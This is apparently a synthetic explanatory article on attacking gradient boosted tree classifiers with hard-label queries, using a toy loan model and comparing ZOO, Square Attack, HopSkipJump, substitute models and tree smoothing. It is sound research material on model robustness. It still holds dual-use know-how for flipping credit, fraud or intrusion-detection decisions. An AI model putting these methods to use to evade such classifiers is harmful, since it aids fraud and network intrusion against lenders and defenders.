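# Attacking gradient boosted decision trees with hard-label queries

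## Boosted trees, adversarial examples and what an attacker can see

A gradient boosted decision tree (GBDT) model is a classifier that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the combined errors of the earlier ones. These models work on tables, with one row for each loan applicant, card payment or network connection and one column for each feature. Banks use them to score credit, payment companies to catch fraud, and security teams to flag malicious traffic. Some of the people whose data is classified want a different prediction, and they control part of their own row. An adversarial example is a slightly changed row that gets a different prediction from the original.

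Most fast methods for finding adversarial examples come from work on neural networks and follow the gradient of the network's output. The output of a GBDT is a step function, so it has no useful gradient. Often the attacker sees even less than the model's numerical output, such as only "approved" or "refused" on a website. Some attacks need only this answer. They submit many slightly different rows and search for the direction in which the smallest change to the row changes the answer.

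### How a boosted ensemble turns a row into a label

A decision tree passes each row through a sequence of comparisons. Each internal node compares one feature with a threshold. For example, it might check whether a person has spent more than 3 years in their current job. Rows at or below the threshold go to the left child and rows above it go to the right, until each row reaches a leaf, which holds a number. Rows that reach the same leaf get the same number, however much they differ otherwise. Since each comparison involves a single feature, the rows that reach a given leaf fill a box with sides parallel to the axes. The box may extend to infinity in some directions.

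Boosting builds the trees one after another. Training starts from a constant score for every row. The algorithm then computes how far each current prediction is from the true label, fits a small tree to those errors, and adds the tree to the sum, usually after shrinking it by a factor called the learning rate:

F_m(x) = F_{m−1}(x) + ν · f_m(x)

Here F_m is the score after m trees, f_m is the newest tree and ν is the learning rate. With labels 0 and 1 and the standard logistic loss, the error is the label minus the predicted probability. If a borrower repaid (label 1) and the ensemble so far gives her a probability of 0.3, the error is 0.7, and the next tree will tend to raise the score in the leaf that contains her and similar borrowers. The "gradient" in the name refers to this error, which is the negative derivative of the loss with respect to the score. An attacker would want a different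 derivative, one taken with respect to the features.

For two classes, the label is the sign of the total. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, write it as f(x) = sign(Σ f_t(x)), where the sum runs over all K trees. With more than two classes, the usual implementations keep one sum per class and predict the class with the largest. Zhang and her colleagues attacked one such model, a handwritten-digit classifier with 200 trees for each of ten classes, or 2,000 in total. A trained random forest has the same form, although its trees are fitted independently and averaged, so attacks on one kind of tree ensemble generally work on the other.

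Most practitioners use one of three open-source libraries, XGBoost, LightGBM or CatBoost. These differ in how they grow trees, how they handle categories and missing values, and how fast they train. Only the trained model matters to an attacker, and in all three libraries it is a list of thresholds and leaf values.

### Where boosted trees stand among models for tables

GBDTs were for many years the most accurate general choice for tabular data, but this is no longer true on small and medium tables. Two alternatives now compete with them on accuracy. One is a neural network trained on the table at hand, such as RealMLP, a multilayer perceptron with carefully chosen default settings. The other is a tabular foundation model. The best known is TabPFN, a transformer that the company Prior Labs pretrained on many synthetic tables. It takes both the labelled and unlabelled rows of a new table as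 input and predicts the missing labels without updating its weights.

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 models on 51 datasets. It ranks them by Elo rating, a system from chess in which a 400-point gap means expected odds of 10 to 1 in a head-to-head comparison. After ordinary tuning of the training settings, CatBoost came first. When the study also combined several tuned versions of the same model, neural networks moved ahead on average. The TabPFN of that time led on the 33 datasets small enough for it, with at most 10,000 training rows.

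By September 2026 the gap on that benchmark had become wide. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) gives the company's own new model 1866 points. RealMLP follows at 1474, LightGBM at 1404, CatBoost at 1394 and XGBoost at 1352, all four with tuning and ensembling. A lead of 462 points over LightGBM corresponds to odds of about 14 to 1. These are the maker's figures, on a benchmark that some of its own staff help to maintain, but a gap of that size is hard to put down to home advantage. The same results also contain a reason to keep using trees. A single tuned CatBoost model, at 1382 points, needs 0.04 seconds to predict 1,000 rows, against 0.44 seconds for TabPFN-3.5. (Tuning CatBoost takes far longer than preparing TabPFN, but a bank does that once in a while and predicts all day.)

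Trees do better in other comparisons. In *OmniTabBench*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran representatives of the three families on 1,815 datasets and found them nearly tied. GBDTs did best on 31.6% of the datasets, neural networks on 33.9% and TabPFN on 34.5%. The study used default settings throughout and an older TabPFN, so it probably understates what foundation models can do now. GBDTs did best on tables with skewed features, which makes sense because a threshold depends only on the order of the values, so one enormous income does not distort it.

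The ranking also depends on table size. In *Beyond IID* (2026), a benchmark of 142 datasets, foundation models match or beat tuned trees and neural networks on tables with up to 100,000 training rows, but fall behind them on larger ones. They also trail on grouped data, where the test rows come from customers, hospitals or countries absent from training. Several contributors work at Prior Labs, so the finding runs against their interest. Prior Labs reported in September that its new model had narrowed these gaps but still trailed on the large tables, where the models ahead of it were tuned neural networks rather than trees.

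In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), Baesens, Goethals and colleagues tested 33 methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults. Two foundation models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, had the best average results, and their gains were largest where rows or defaults were scarce. The researchers nevertheless describe gradient boosting as the standard solution for lenders who want a highly accurate scorecard. Banks adopt new methods more slowly than benchmarks change, so they will probably keep using GBDTs to make decisions about people for a good while.

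Switching to foundation models would not solve the problem either. Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, attacked TabPFNv2 and TabICL on a credit dataset. Under attack, the two models correctly classified only 8.5% and 10.2% of the positive-class rows, compared with 52.6% for the most robust specialised model. The attacker had full knowledge of the models and a generous limit on the size of the change, so these figures describe a bad case. But Djilani and colleagues also used the foundation models as stand-ins for other models, and the adversarial examples they built this way fooled XGBoost and random forests.

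### A loan model with three trees

A model small enough to check by hand makes the rest easier to follow. A lender scores applicants on two features, years in the current job and savings in thousands of dollars. Neither can be negative. The model has three trees:

- T1 gives +1 if years > 3, and −1 otherwise.
- T2 gives +1 if savings > 4, and −1 otherwise.
- T3 gives +2 if years > 6 and savings ≤ 1, and −0.5 otherwise.

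The lender approves the loan if the sum exceeds 0. An applicant who has just started a job and has no savings is at the point (0, 0). Her sum is −1 − 1 − 0.5 = −2.5, so the lender refuses the loan.

The thresholds 3 and 6 cut the years axis into three stretches, and the thresholds 1 and 4 do the same to savings. Together they make nine cells, and inside a cell every tree reaches the same leaf, so the score is constant:

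| | Savings ≤ 1 | 1 < savings ≤ 4 | Savings > 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Years ≤ 3** | −2.5 (refuse) | −2.5 (refuse) | −0.5 (refuse) |
| **3 < years ≤ 6** | −0.5 (refuse) | −0.5 (refuse) | +1.5 (approve) |
| **Years > 6** | +2 (approve) | −0.5 (refuse) | +1.5 (approve) |

The model approves in two separate regions. Region A consists of the two cells with more than 3 years and more than 4 thousand in savings, and both score +1.5. Region B is the cell with more than 6 years and at most 1 thousand in savings. Its score of +2 is the highest the model can give.

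A loan officer would expect region A but not region B. In region B, the lender approves an applicant with seven years in the job and no savings. If she saves 2,000 dollars, her score drops to −0.5 and the lender refuses her, but if she saves 5,000, the lender approves her again. Boosting can produce such a rule if the training data contains a few long-serving employees with almost no savings who all happened to repay. The first two trees give them a total of 0, the errors on these rows all have the same sign, and a third tree can isolate them in a leaf with a large positive value. An overfitted model can contain many such pockets, and they matter to an attacker because one may be closer to a refused application than any approval region the lender intended.

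### The smallest change that flips the decision

The attacker adds a change δ to the original row x0 and submits x0 + δ. An untargeted attack succeeds if the prediction changes at all, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model predicts a particular class. For example, an attacker who wants to get a flood past a traffic classifier with the classes "normal", "scan" and "flood" needs a targeted attack with "normal" as the target, because having the flood classified as a scan wouldn't help her. When there are only two classes, as in the loan example, the two kinds of attack are the same.

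Among all the changes that work, the smallest measures how fragile the prediction is. Zhang and colleagues define the minimal adversarial perturbation as

r* = min ‖δ‖ subject to f(x0 + δ) ≠ f(x0)

where the double bars stand for a norm, that is, a rule for the size of a change. Four such rules are in common use, and they disagree. Consider the change δ = (3, 4), which means three more years and four thousand more dollars. It changes two features, so its L0 size is 2. (L0 is not strictly a norm, but the name has stuck.) The L1 norm adds the absolute changes and gives 7. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, √(9 + 16) = 5. The L∞ norm takes the largest single change, 4.

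That vector happens to lead from the applicant at (0, 0) to the nearest corner of region A. The shortest way to region B is (6, 0), six more years and no change in savings. Side by side:

| Norm | To region A: (3, 4) | To region B: (6, 0) | r* for the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 2 | 1 | 1, in region B |
| L1 | 7 | 6 | 6, in region B |
| L2 | 5 | 6 | 5, in region A |
| L∞ | 4 | 6 | 4, in region A |

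The choice of norm therefore affects both the distance and which region counts as nearest. The choice of units matters just as much. The table treats one year as equal to a thousand dollars. If the lender recorded savings in single dollars, region A would be about 4,000 units away under L2, while region B would still be 6 units away. Whether an applicant could produce six more years of employment is a separate question of which changed rows could exist in reality.

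The point (3, 4) itself still scores −2.5, because both thresholds require a strictly larger value. The attacker has to go slightly further, for example to (3.001, 4.001), so she can get as close as she likes to an L2 distance of 5 but can't reach it exactly. Here r* is therefore an infimum rather than a minimum.

Djilani and colleagues instead fix a maximum size ε for the change, require the changed row to satisfy the rules of the domain (a salary cannot be negative), and count how often an attack succeeds within that limit. If r* over the rows that obey those rules is known, no attack can succeed when ε is below r*, and some attack succeeds whenever ε is above it. In practice r* is rarely known. If an attack finds an adversarial example at distortion 5.8, r* is at most 5.8. A failed attack doesn't establish a lower bound on r*, because a better search might have succeeded.

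### Three levels of access

How an attacker can search depends on what she gets back.

An attacker with white-box access has the model itself, including every threshold and leaf value. For the loan model, she could write out the table of nine cells and read off the answer without submitting an application. White-box access is more common than it sounds, because people leak model files and a lender's own security team has full access when it tests the model.

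With score-based access, she can only submit rows, but each reply includes a score or probability. Zhang and her colleagues call this the soft-label setting. For (0, 0), the reply would be −2.5, or about 0.08 if the lender converts the score into a probability with the usual logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)).

With hard-label access the reply is "refused". Each submission of this kind is a hard-label query.

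The gap between the last two levels shows up as soon as she tries something else:

| Row submitted (years, savings) | White-box: leaf values | Score-based reply | Hard-label reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −1, −1, −0.5 | −2.5 (probability 0.08) | refused |
| (4, 0) | +1, −1, −0.5 | −0.5 (probability 0.38) | refused |
| (4, 5) | +1, +1, −0.5 | +1.5 (probability 0.82) | approved |

An attacker who gets scores learns from the second row that four years in the job brought her much closer to approval. If she gets only labels, she learns that (4, 0) is also refused but can't tell whether she has made progress, because all six refused cells look the same to her. She can detect only whether two rows lie on opposite sides of the boundary between refusal and approval, and each test takes a query, which the lender may charge for, limit or log.

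For that reason, hard-label attacks usually start from a row that already gets the answer the attacker wants, such as an applicant with ten years in the job and 10,000 dollars saved. The attacker then moves that row towards (0, 0) while keeping the approval.

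## Why tree ensembles give an attacker no useful gradient

An attacker with white-box access to a neural network has a more direct method than moving an approved row towards a refused one. She can compute the derivative of the score with respect to each feature and change the row in the direction that raises the score fastest. This doesn't work against a GBDT, even if she knows every threshold and leaf value, because the derivative is zero almost everywhere.

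### A flat score inside every cell

The score F is constant inside a cell, so F(x + δ) = F(x) for any row x in the cell and any δ small enough to keep x + δ there. The partial derivative ∂F/∂x_j is therefore zero for each feature j. At a threshold where the score jumps, the derivative does not exist.

If only the years in the job increase for the refused applicant at (0, 0), her score stays at −2.5 up to year 3, rises to −0.5 just above it, and rises to +2 just above year 6. The derivative of her score with respect to years in the job is zero at her starting point, even though increasing those years alone can get her approved. Converting the score into a probability leaves the derivative at zero, because the probability stays at 0.08 as long as the score stays at −2.5.

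This is not the gradient that gives gradient boosting its name. The chain rule shows how the two are related:

∂L/∂x_j = (∂L/∂F) · (∂F/∂x_j)

The loss L measures how wrong the prediction is. Training uses only the first factor, the derivative of L with respect to the score. (XGBoost also uses the second derivative with respect to the score.) The attacker needs the whole product, which is zero because the second factor is zero.

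Three standard attacks depend on that product. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) adds ε · sign(∂L/∂x_j) to each feature, where ε is the largest change allowed. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM returns the original row. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of this kind and pulls the row back whenever it strays too far, but a hundred steps of length zero get no further than one. Starting from a random nearby point doesn't rescue it, because that point lies in some cell as well. The Carlini–Wagner attack minimizes

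‖x − x0‖² + c · M(x)

where M is the lead of the original class over its closest rival and c is a weight. On a GBDT only the distance term has a slope, and following it downhill leads straight back to x0.

Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, noted that gradient-based methods fail on GBDTs even in the white-box setting. This rules out a large share of existing attacks. The literature review *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) reports that 13 of 19 gradient-based attacks on tabular data are adapted from methods for images, and suggests that small changes to existing attacks may be enough in many situations. That is plausible for neural networks trained on tables, but a GBDT needs a different kind of attack.

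### Small steps and large steps

An attacker who gets scores can try to estimate the slope from them. ZOO, short for zeroth order optimization, does this for neural networks. For each feature i, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, query the model on both sides of the current row and compute

ĝ_i = [f(x + h·e_i) − f(x − h·e_i)] / 2h

where f is a loss computed from the returned scores, e_i is a change in feature i alone, and h is 0.0001. They then treat ĝ_i as the derivative and take a step. They wrote that the method could in principle attack other kinds of classifier, but the convergence results they cite assume a smooth function.

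Suppose this formula is applied to the loan model, with the score itself as f. For an applicant with 2 years in the job and no savings, the scores at 1.9999 and 2.0001 years are both −2.5, so the estimate is zero. For an applicant with exactly 3 years, the two scores are −2.5 and −0.5, so the estimate is 2/0.0002, or 10,000 points per year. That number is no more useful than the zero, because halving h would double it. Nonzero estimates are also rare. If tenure is spread evenly between 0 and 10 years, about one applicant in 25,000 is within 0.0001 years of a threshold.

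The scores do contain information about larger changes to the input. As the comparison of (0, 0) with (4, 0) showed, four years in the job bring the applicant closer to approval. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses comparisons of this kind. It tries random changes one at a time and keeps each one only if the loss falls. The L∞ version sets each feature to one end of its permitted range, x_i − ε or x_i + ε. A later change can move a group of features from one end to the other, a jump of 2ε.

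Suppose ε is 5 and negative values are not allowed. Each of the applicant's features can then be 0 or 5. The attack might try (5, 0), which raises the score to −0.5, and keep that change. It might then try (5, 5), which raises the score to +1.5 and gets the applicant approved. If ε were 3.5, the attack could still raise the score to −0.5 but could never get approval, which is the right result because r* under L∞ is 4. Square Attack only looks for a change within ε that works and doesn't try to find the smallest one.

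Andriushchenko and his co-authors designed Square Attack for images. It changes square patches of neighbouring pixels, but neighbouring columns in a table may be unrelated. Their convergence analysis assumes a smooth function, so it gives no guarantee for trees. Because the search visits only the corners of the permitted box, it can also miss an approval region in the middle. Despite these limitations, Square Attack works where ZOO does not. Andriushchenko and his co-authors warned that both white-box attacks and attacks based on finite differences can make a model look more robust than it is.

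### A comparison on security data

In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (July 2026), Rajhans and Khawarev measured the difference. They trained XGBoost and random forest classifiers on four security datasets: phishing web addresses (48 features), network traffic from UNSW-NB15 (43) and NF-ToN-IoT (10), and encrypted connections from HIKARI-2021 (83). They rescaled every feature to a standard deviation of 1 and allowed each to change by at most 0.3.

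Their robustness index is the model's average accuracy as the permitted change ε grows from 0 to its maximum:

RI = (1/ε_max) ∫ Acc(ε) dε

If an attack has no effect, the index equals the ordinary accuracy. A low index means the attack succeeds at small ε. The table also includes HopSkipJump, a label-only attack.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy without attack | RI, ZOO | RI, Square Attack | RI, HopSkipJump |
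|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.362 | 0.653 |
| Phishing | Random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.793 | 0.805 |
| UNSW-NB15 | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.299 | 0.806 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Random forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.184 | 0.844 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.460 | 0.516 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.482 | 0.517 |
| HIKARI-2021 | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.438 | 0.894 |
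| HIKARI-2021 | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.492 | 0.619 |

Square Attack brings the phishing model down to 0.362, although the model looks almost perfectly robust when tested with ZOO alone. HopSkipJump also does more damage to XGBoost than ZOO does on all four datasets, even though it gets less information from each query. It works at the decision boundary, where a small move can change the label, while ZOO starts deep inside a cell.

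Examining more features or taking more steps did not make ZOO more effective on the phishing data. When Rajhans and Khawarev raised the share of features it examined from 12% to 100%, XGBoost's index stayed at 0.970. In a separate test, they raised the number of steps from 20 to 200, and the index stayed at 0.920. On UNSW-NB15, examining more features lowered the index from 0.964 to 0.852, so some of ZOO's probes must have crossed useful thresholds. The index was still far above the 0.299 under Square Attack.

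ZOO did better against random forests, which the study attributes to smoother boundaries. But a random forest is piecewise constant, just like a GBDT, so a likelier explanation is that its steps are smaller and closer together. On the first two datasets, the forests' trees were up to 12 levels deep and could each hold 4,095 comparisons, while XGBoost's six-level trees could hold 63. With more thresholds, a probe of a given width is more likely to cross one. This doesn't make forests safer in general, and on UNSW-NB15 the forest did worse than XGBoost under Square Attack.

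The main figures come from single runs, on 300 test rows for ZOO and Square Attack and 120 for HopSkipJump. But Rajhans and Khawarev repeated the comparison between ZOO and Square Attack on XGBoost with five random seeds. The average gap was between 0.534 and 0.575 on every dataset, with a standard deviation of at most 0.035, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Some of the less important figures are less reliable. For example, the study reports the forest's index under ZOO on UNSW-NB15 as 0.806 in one place and 0.949 in another.

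The attacks also had different query budgets. On the phishing data, ZOO failed despite having 980 queries for each value of ε, compared with 150 for Square Attack. The budget matters more for HopSkipJump, which had only eight rounds with 20 samples each to estimate a direction. The study is therefore weak evidence of how well label-only attacks can do with a realistic budget. ZOO also had no success against CatBoost in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026), so its failure is not limited to XGBoost.

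### Missing gradients as a defence

Some researchers count the missing gradient as a security benefit. Zaman and Shahzad (2026), in *SHIELD-IDS*, added XGBoost and LightGBM to a network intrusion detection system, arguing that the models' piecewise-constant output makes them "structurally opaque to gradient-based adversaries". The system also filters out unusual inputs, smooths the rest and takes a majority vote among six models.

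The experiments don't test that argument. Zaman and Shahzad attacked the ensemble's neural network with FGSM and its random forest with ZOO, but they didn't attack either boosted model. On their main dataset, the full defence classified 84.5% of the attacked rows correctly, compared with 86.5% for an undefended support vector machine, a simpler kind of classifier. The support vector machine's precision and F1 score match those of a classifier that gives every row the same label, so such a classifier would apparently have beaten the defence too.

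Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine neural-network defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or otherwise unusable. They broke six of the seven completely and the other one partially. They call gradients "shattered" when an operation has no derivative or a misleading one. Trees also fit this description, although nobody designed them to hide their gradients.

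Athalye and his colleagues also listed signs that a model only looks robust. Two are that an attack with less information beats one with more, and that allowing larger changes to the input doesn't make an attack more successful. XGBoost shows both in the July 2026 study. HopSkipJump, which uses only labels, beats ZOO, and on the phishing data ZOO gains almost nothing as ε grows.

Label-only attacks test more directly whether the missing gradient protects tree ensembles. *Boundary on the Table* (2025) reports success rates of 95.8% against XGBoost, 96.1% against CatBoost, 95.9% against random forests, and 97.4% against logistic regression, which does have a gradient. These rates don't measure how large the changes were, but they suggest that the missing gradient offers very little protection against an attack that doesn't use one. The attacker does have to use a different method and may need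 more queries.

### Substitute models and smoothed trees

An attacker can still get a gradient in two ways. The first is to train a substitute, a differentiable model that imitates the target. The attacker submits rows to the target, collects the labels and fits the substitute to them. She then runs a gradient attack on the substitute and submits the resulting adversarial examples to the target, hoping they transfer.

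In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) found that a single decision tree trained on images of handwritten digits misclassified 87.42% of the adversarial examples made for a logistic regression model. With 800 queries and a logistic regression substitute, they also got classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google to misclassify 96.19% and 88.94% of inputs. Djilani and colleagues, using foundation models as substitutes, showed that adversarial examples can also transfer to boosted ensembles.

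However, the gradient leads to the substitute's boundary, which may be some way from the target's. A logistic regression substitute, for example, would separate approved from refused applicants with one straight line. It could not represent region A and the pocket in region B as separate areas, so an attacker who followed its gradient might never learn that six more years with no savings would be enough. Papernot and colleagues reported substitutes that agreed with the target on more than 80% of labels for four kinds of model, not including decision trees. Cheng and colleagues note that substitute attacks usually need much larger changes and succeed less often.

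The second way is to smooth the trees. The attacker replaces each hard comparison, such as "years > 3", with a sigmoid σ((years − 3)/τ) that rises gradually from 0 to 1. A larger temperature τ makes the rise more gradual. In the loan model with τ = 1, the smoothed score at (0, 0) has a slope of about 0.095 per year in the job and 0.034 per thousand dollars saved, so the attacker has a direction to follow.

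But the smoothed model can disagree with the real one. At 5.5 years and no savings, its score is about 0.07, which means approval, while the real score is −0.5 and the lender refuses. A smaller τ brings the two models closer but flattens the slope again. At τ = 0.1, the slope with respect to years at (0, 0) is about 2 × 10⁻¹².

Athalye and colleagues developed backward pass differentiable approximation, a partial remedy for neural networks. The attacker runs the real model to get the output and uses the smooth stand-in only to compute the gradient. In their experiments, using the stand-in for both was much less effective or failed completely. The method still requires the stand-in to stay close to the original, and *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques* (2020) proposed a defence that breaks this condition. Attackers face the same difficulty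 with undefended trees, because a stand-in that closely follows the steps in the trees' output is nearly flat between them.

Smoothing also requires the thresholds and leaf values, which an attacker with hard-label access doesn't have. With only hard labels, though, neural networks present the same problem as trees, because the label of any classifier is a step function of the input. Cheng and colleagues therefore minimized the distance to the decision boundary as a function of direction, rather than using the slope of the model's output. This distance usually changes gradually with direction, even when the output does not change gradually with the input.

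## The distance to the decision boundary as a function of direction

The refused applicant at (0, 0) can pick a direction, such as one thousand dollars more in savings for every extra year in the job, and find out how far she has to move in that direction before the lender approves her. She can then compare that distance with the distance in another direction.

### A number that labels can measure

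For an original row x0 with label y0, Cheng and colleagues defined the function that their attack minimizes as

g(θ) = min λ > 0 such that f(x0 + λ · θ/‖θ‖) ≠ y0

where f returns only the label and θ is a vector with one entry for each feature. Dividing θ by its length leaves only its direction, so (1, 1) and (5, 5) have the same g. With the L2 norm, λ is the straight-line distance from x0, and g(θ) is the distance at which the label first changes.

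For a targeted attack with target class t, the condition becomes f(x0 + λ · θ/‖θ‖) = t. Suppose a ray from a row labelled "flood" enters the "scan" region at distance 2 and the "normal" region at distance 5. The untargeted g is then 2, and the targeted g for "normal" is 5. In any direction, the targeted distance is at least as large as the untargeted one.

Minimizing g gives the smallest adversarial change because every change δ consists of a length and a direction. Finding the shortest δ that works is therefore the same as finding the shortest successful length in each direction and then taking the best direction:

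r* = min g(θ), with the adversarial example at x* = x0 + g(θ*) · θ*/‖θ*‖

Here θ* is the direction with the smallest g. For the applicant, θ* is (3, 4) and g(θ*) is 5, so x* = 5 · (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), the corner of region A. She has to go slightly past that point to get approval.

Some directions never lead to another class. If the applicant only adds savings, her years in the job stay at 0 and the lender refuses her however much she saves. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines g as an infimum and sets it to +∞ when no λ works. According to *Finding Optimal Tangent Points for Reducing Distortions of Hard-label Attacks* (2021), finding any direction with a finite g may be difficult on complex models. An attacker who already has a row x with the label she wants can avoid this problem by starting with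 θ = x − x0, because g(θ) is then at most ‖x − x0‖. For the approved applicant with ten years in the job and 10,000 dollars saved, θ is (10, 10) and g(θ) is at most 14.14.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) still use this definition in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, where they describe this family of attacks as a search for the unit vector with the smallest g.

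### Coarse steps, then halving

To measure g in a new direction, the attacker first submits rows at distances α, 2α, 3α and so on until the label changes. The boundary must then lie between the last two rows. She repeatedly tests the midpoint of that interval and keeps the half whose ends have different labels, until the interval is no longer than a chosen tolerance.

At 45°, where years and savings grow at the same rate, the applicant needs more than 4 of each, because the savings threshold is the higher one. The true distance is 4√2, or 5.657. With steps of 1 and a tolerance of 0.01, the search goes as follows:

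| Query | Distance | Years and savings, each | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | up to 3.54 | refused |
| 6 | 6 | 4.24 | approved |
| 7 | 5.5 | 3.89 | refused |
| 8 | 5.75 | 4.07 | approved |
| 9 | 5.625 | 3.98 | refused |
| 10 | 5.6875 | 4.02 | approved |
| 11 | 5.6563 | 3.9996 | refused |
| 12 | 5.6719 | 4.01 | approved |
| 13 | 5.6641 | 4.005 | approved |

Six coarse queries and seven halvings place the boundary between 5.656 and 5.664. The procedure returns the upper end, 5.664, so the returned row is one the lender has approved. Each further query halves the interval, so only ten more would make the estimate about 1,000 times more precise.

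An attacker has to measure g many times, mostly in directions close to one she has already measured. For these, Cheng and colleagues use a local version that needs fewer queries and starts from the previous value v. If the row at distance v in the new direction still has the original label, the attacker increases the distance by 1% at a time until the label changes. If the label has already changed, she decreases the distance by 1% at a time until the original label comes back. She then halves the interval as before.

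Suppose the applicant changes direction from 45° to 46°, where the true distance is 5.561. The lender approves the row at distances 5.664 and 5.607, then refuses it at 5.551. Four halvings bring the interval below 0.01, making seven queries in total. Starting from zero would again have taken 13 queries.

### The loan example in every direction

Let φ be the angle between the ray and the years axis. A row at distance λ then has λ cos φ years and λ sin φ thousand dollars of savings. Since neither can be negative, only angles from 0° to 90° matter.

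The ray enters region B when years pass 6, at distance 6/cos φ, and leaves it when savings pass 1, at distance 1/sin φ. It meets the region only if it enters before it leaves, which requires tan φ < 1/6, or φ below 9.46°. To enter region A, the ray has to pass both 3 years and 4 thousand dollars, which happens at the larger of 3/cos φ and 4/sin φ. Therefore

g(φ) = 6/cos φ if tan φ < 1/6, and g(φ) = max(3/cos φ, 4/sin φ) otherwise.

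| Angle φ | g(φ) | Where the ray first gets approval |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 6.00 | Region B |
| 5° | 6.02 | Region B |
| 9° | 6.07 | Region B |
| just below 9.46° | 6.08 | Region B |
| 9.46° | 24.33 | Region A |
| 20° | 11.70 | Region A |
| 30° | 8.00 | Region A |
| 45° | 5.66 | Region A |
| 53.13° | 5.00 | Region A, at its corner |
| 60° | 6.00 | Region A |
| 75° | 11.59 | Region A |
| 90° | ∞ | nowhere |

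Over most of this range, g has a slope the attacker can follow, which the score did not. At 45° the score is flat, but g falls by about 0.1 for each degree the ray turns towards the savings axis. The attacker can detect this decrease using labels alone and follow it to 53.13°, where g reaches its global minimum of 5.

The minimum of g is a kink, where the slope changes sign without being zero. Just before the kink, savings are the last feature to reach their threshold, and g falls at 3.75 per radian. Just after it, years are the last, and g rises at 6.67 per radian. Such kinks are typical of trees, because the closest point of a box is often a corner. An algorithm that stops only when the slope is small may step back and forth across the minimum without settling.

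There is also a local minimum of 6 at 0°. An attacker who starts from an approved employee with seven years in the job and no savings is already at this minimum, and any small turn increases the distance. To reach the shorter distance in region A, she would have to turn past 9.46°, where the distance quadruples. She ends up with a change 20% larger than necessary.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate a similar trap with three trees on two features. The attacker starts at one corner of the decision boundary, and a better corner lies further along it, but the path between them passes through the point (5, 10), which is farther from the original row than the starting corner. An attack that moves along the boundary and accepts only improvements never gets past this point. Zhang and colleagues attribute such traps to the "rugged" decision boundaries of tree ensembles.

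With the L∞ norm, dividing θ by its largest entry makes λ the largest change to any single feature, so g is exactly 6 for every ray that meets region B and exactly 4 for every ray between 45° and 53.13°. The attacker again has no slope to follow in either range, although in the second she is already at the minimum. Cheng and colleagues warned that the maximum in this norm makes g harder to optimize. They replaced λ with the sum, over all features, of the squared amount by which each change exceeds the permitted ε. With ε = 3.5, this sum falls from 0.50 at 45° to 0.25 at 48.8° and then stays level. For region B, however, it is 6.25 in every direction, so the replacement doesn't help there.

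### When the distance is continuous

The function g can be discontinuous for a GBDT, as it is for the loan model, where it jumps from 6.08 to 24.33. Cheng and colleagues showed pictures of g for three small classifiers, one of them a GBDT with two features, and wrote that even if the classifier is not continuous, g(θ) "is still continuous". This may be true of the GBDT in their picture, but it is false of GBDTs in general. Elsewhere in the paper they say, more cautiously, that g is "usually continuous".

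The geometry of cells shows where jumps come from. Consider a ray from (0, 0) whose unit direction has entries θ_j, all positive, and an approved cell with lower threshold l_j and upper threshold u_j on feature j. The ray enters the cell when the last feature passes its lower threshold, and leaves when the first one passes its upper threshold:

entry = max over j of l_j/θ_j, exit = min over j of u_j/θ_j

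The ray meets the cell if the entry distance is less than the exit distance, and g is the smallest entry distance among all the approved cells it meets. As the ray turns, each entry distance changes gradually. The feature that determines the entry distance can change, or a different cell can become the nearest, and either can produce a kink in g. The distance g jumps when the entry and exit distances for the nearest cell become equal, so that the ray no longer meets that cell, and the next approved cell on the ray is farther away. In the loan model this happens at the corner (6, 1) of region B.

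More generally, g is continuous at a direction θ if the ray passes straight into the interior of the other class at distance g(θ) and does not touch the edge of that class any earlier. A slightly different ray then crosses the boundary at almost the same distance. The ray at 9.46° fails the second condition because it touches region B at (6, 1) without entering it. The ray at 53.13° also goes through a corner, but it continues into the interior of region A, so g has a kink there and no jump.

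For tree ensembles, g is continuous in every direction with a finite distance if no ray from x0 returns to the original class after leaving it and no value in x0 lies exactly on a threshold. The first condition means that the region of the original class is star-shaped around x0, so the straight line from x0 to any point in the region stays inside it. Without T3, the loan model would satisfy both conditions, and g would be max(3/cos φ, 4/sin φ) throughout. With T3, the ray at 5° enters the approved region at distance 6.02, leaves it at 11.47 and enters it again at 45.9.

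For models with smooth scores, Ma and colleagues proved a stronger result. Let h(θ, λ) be the lead of the original class at distance λ along θ. If the lead is a continuously differentiable function of the input, g(θ) is finite and ∂h/∂λ is not zero at the crossing, then g has a gradient at θ, given by

∇g(θ) = −∇_θ h / (∂h/∂λ)

A GBDT does not meet these conditions, because ∂h/∂λ is zero or undefined everywhere. Its g still has a slope in most directions because the boundary is made of flat faces, and the distance to a flat face changes smoothly as the ray turns.

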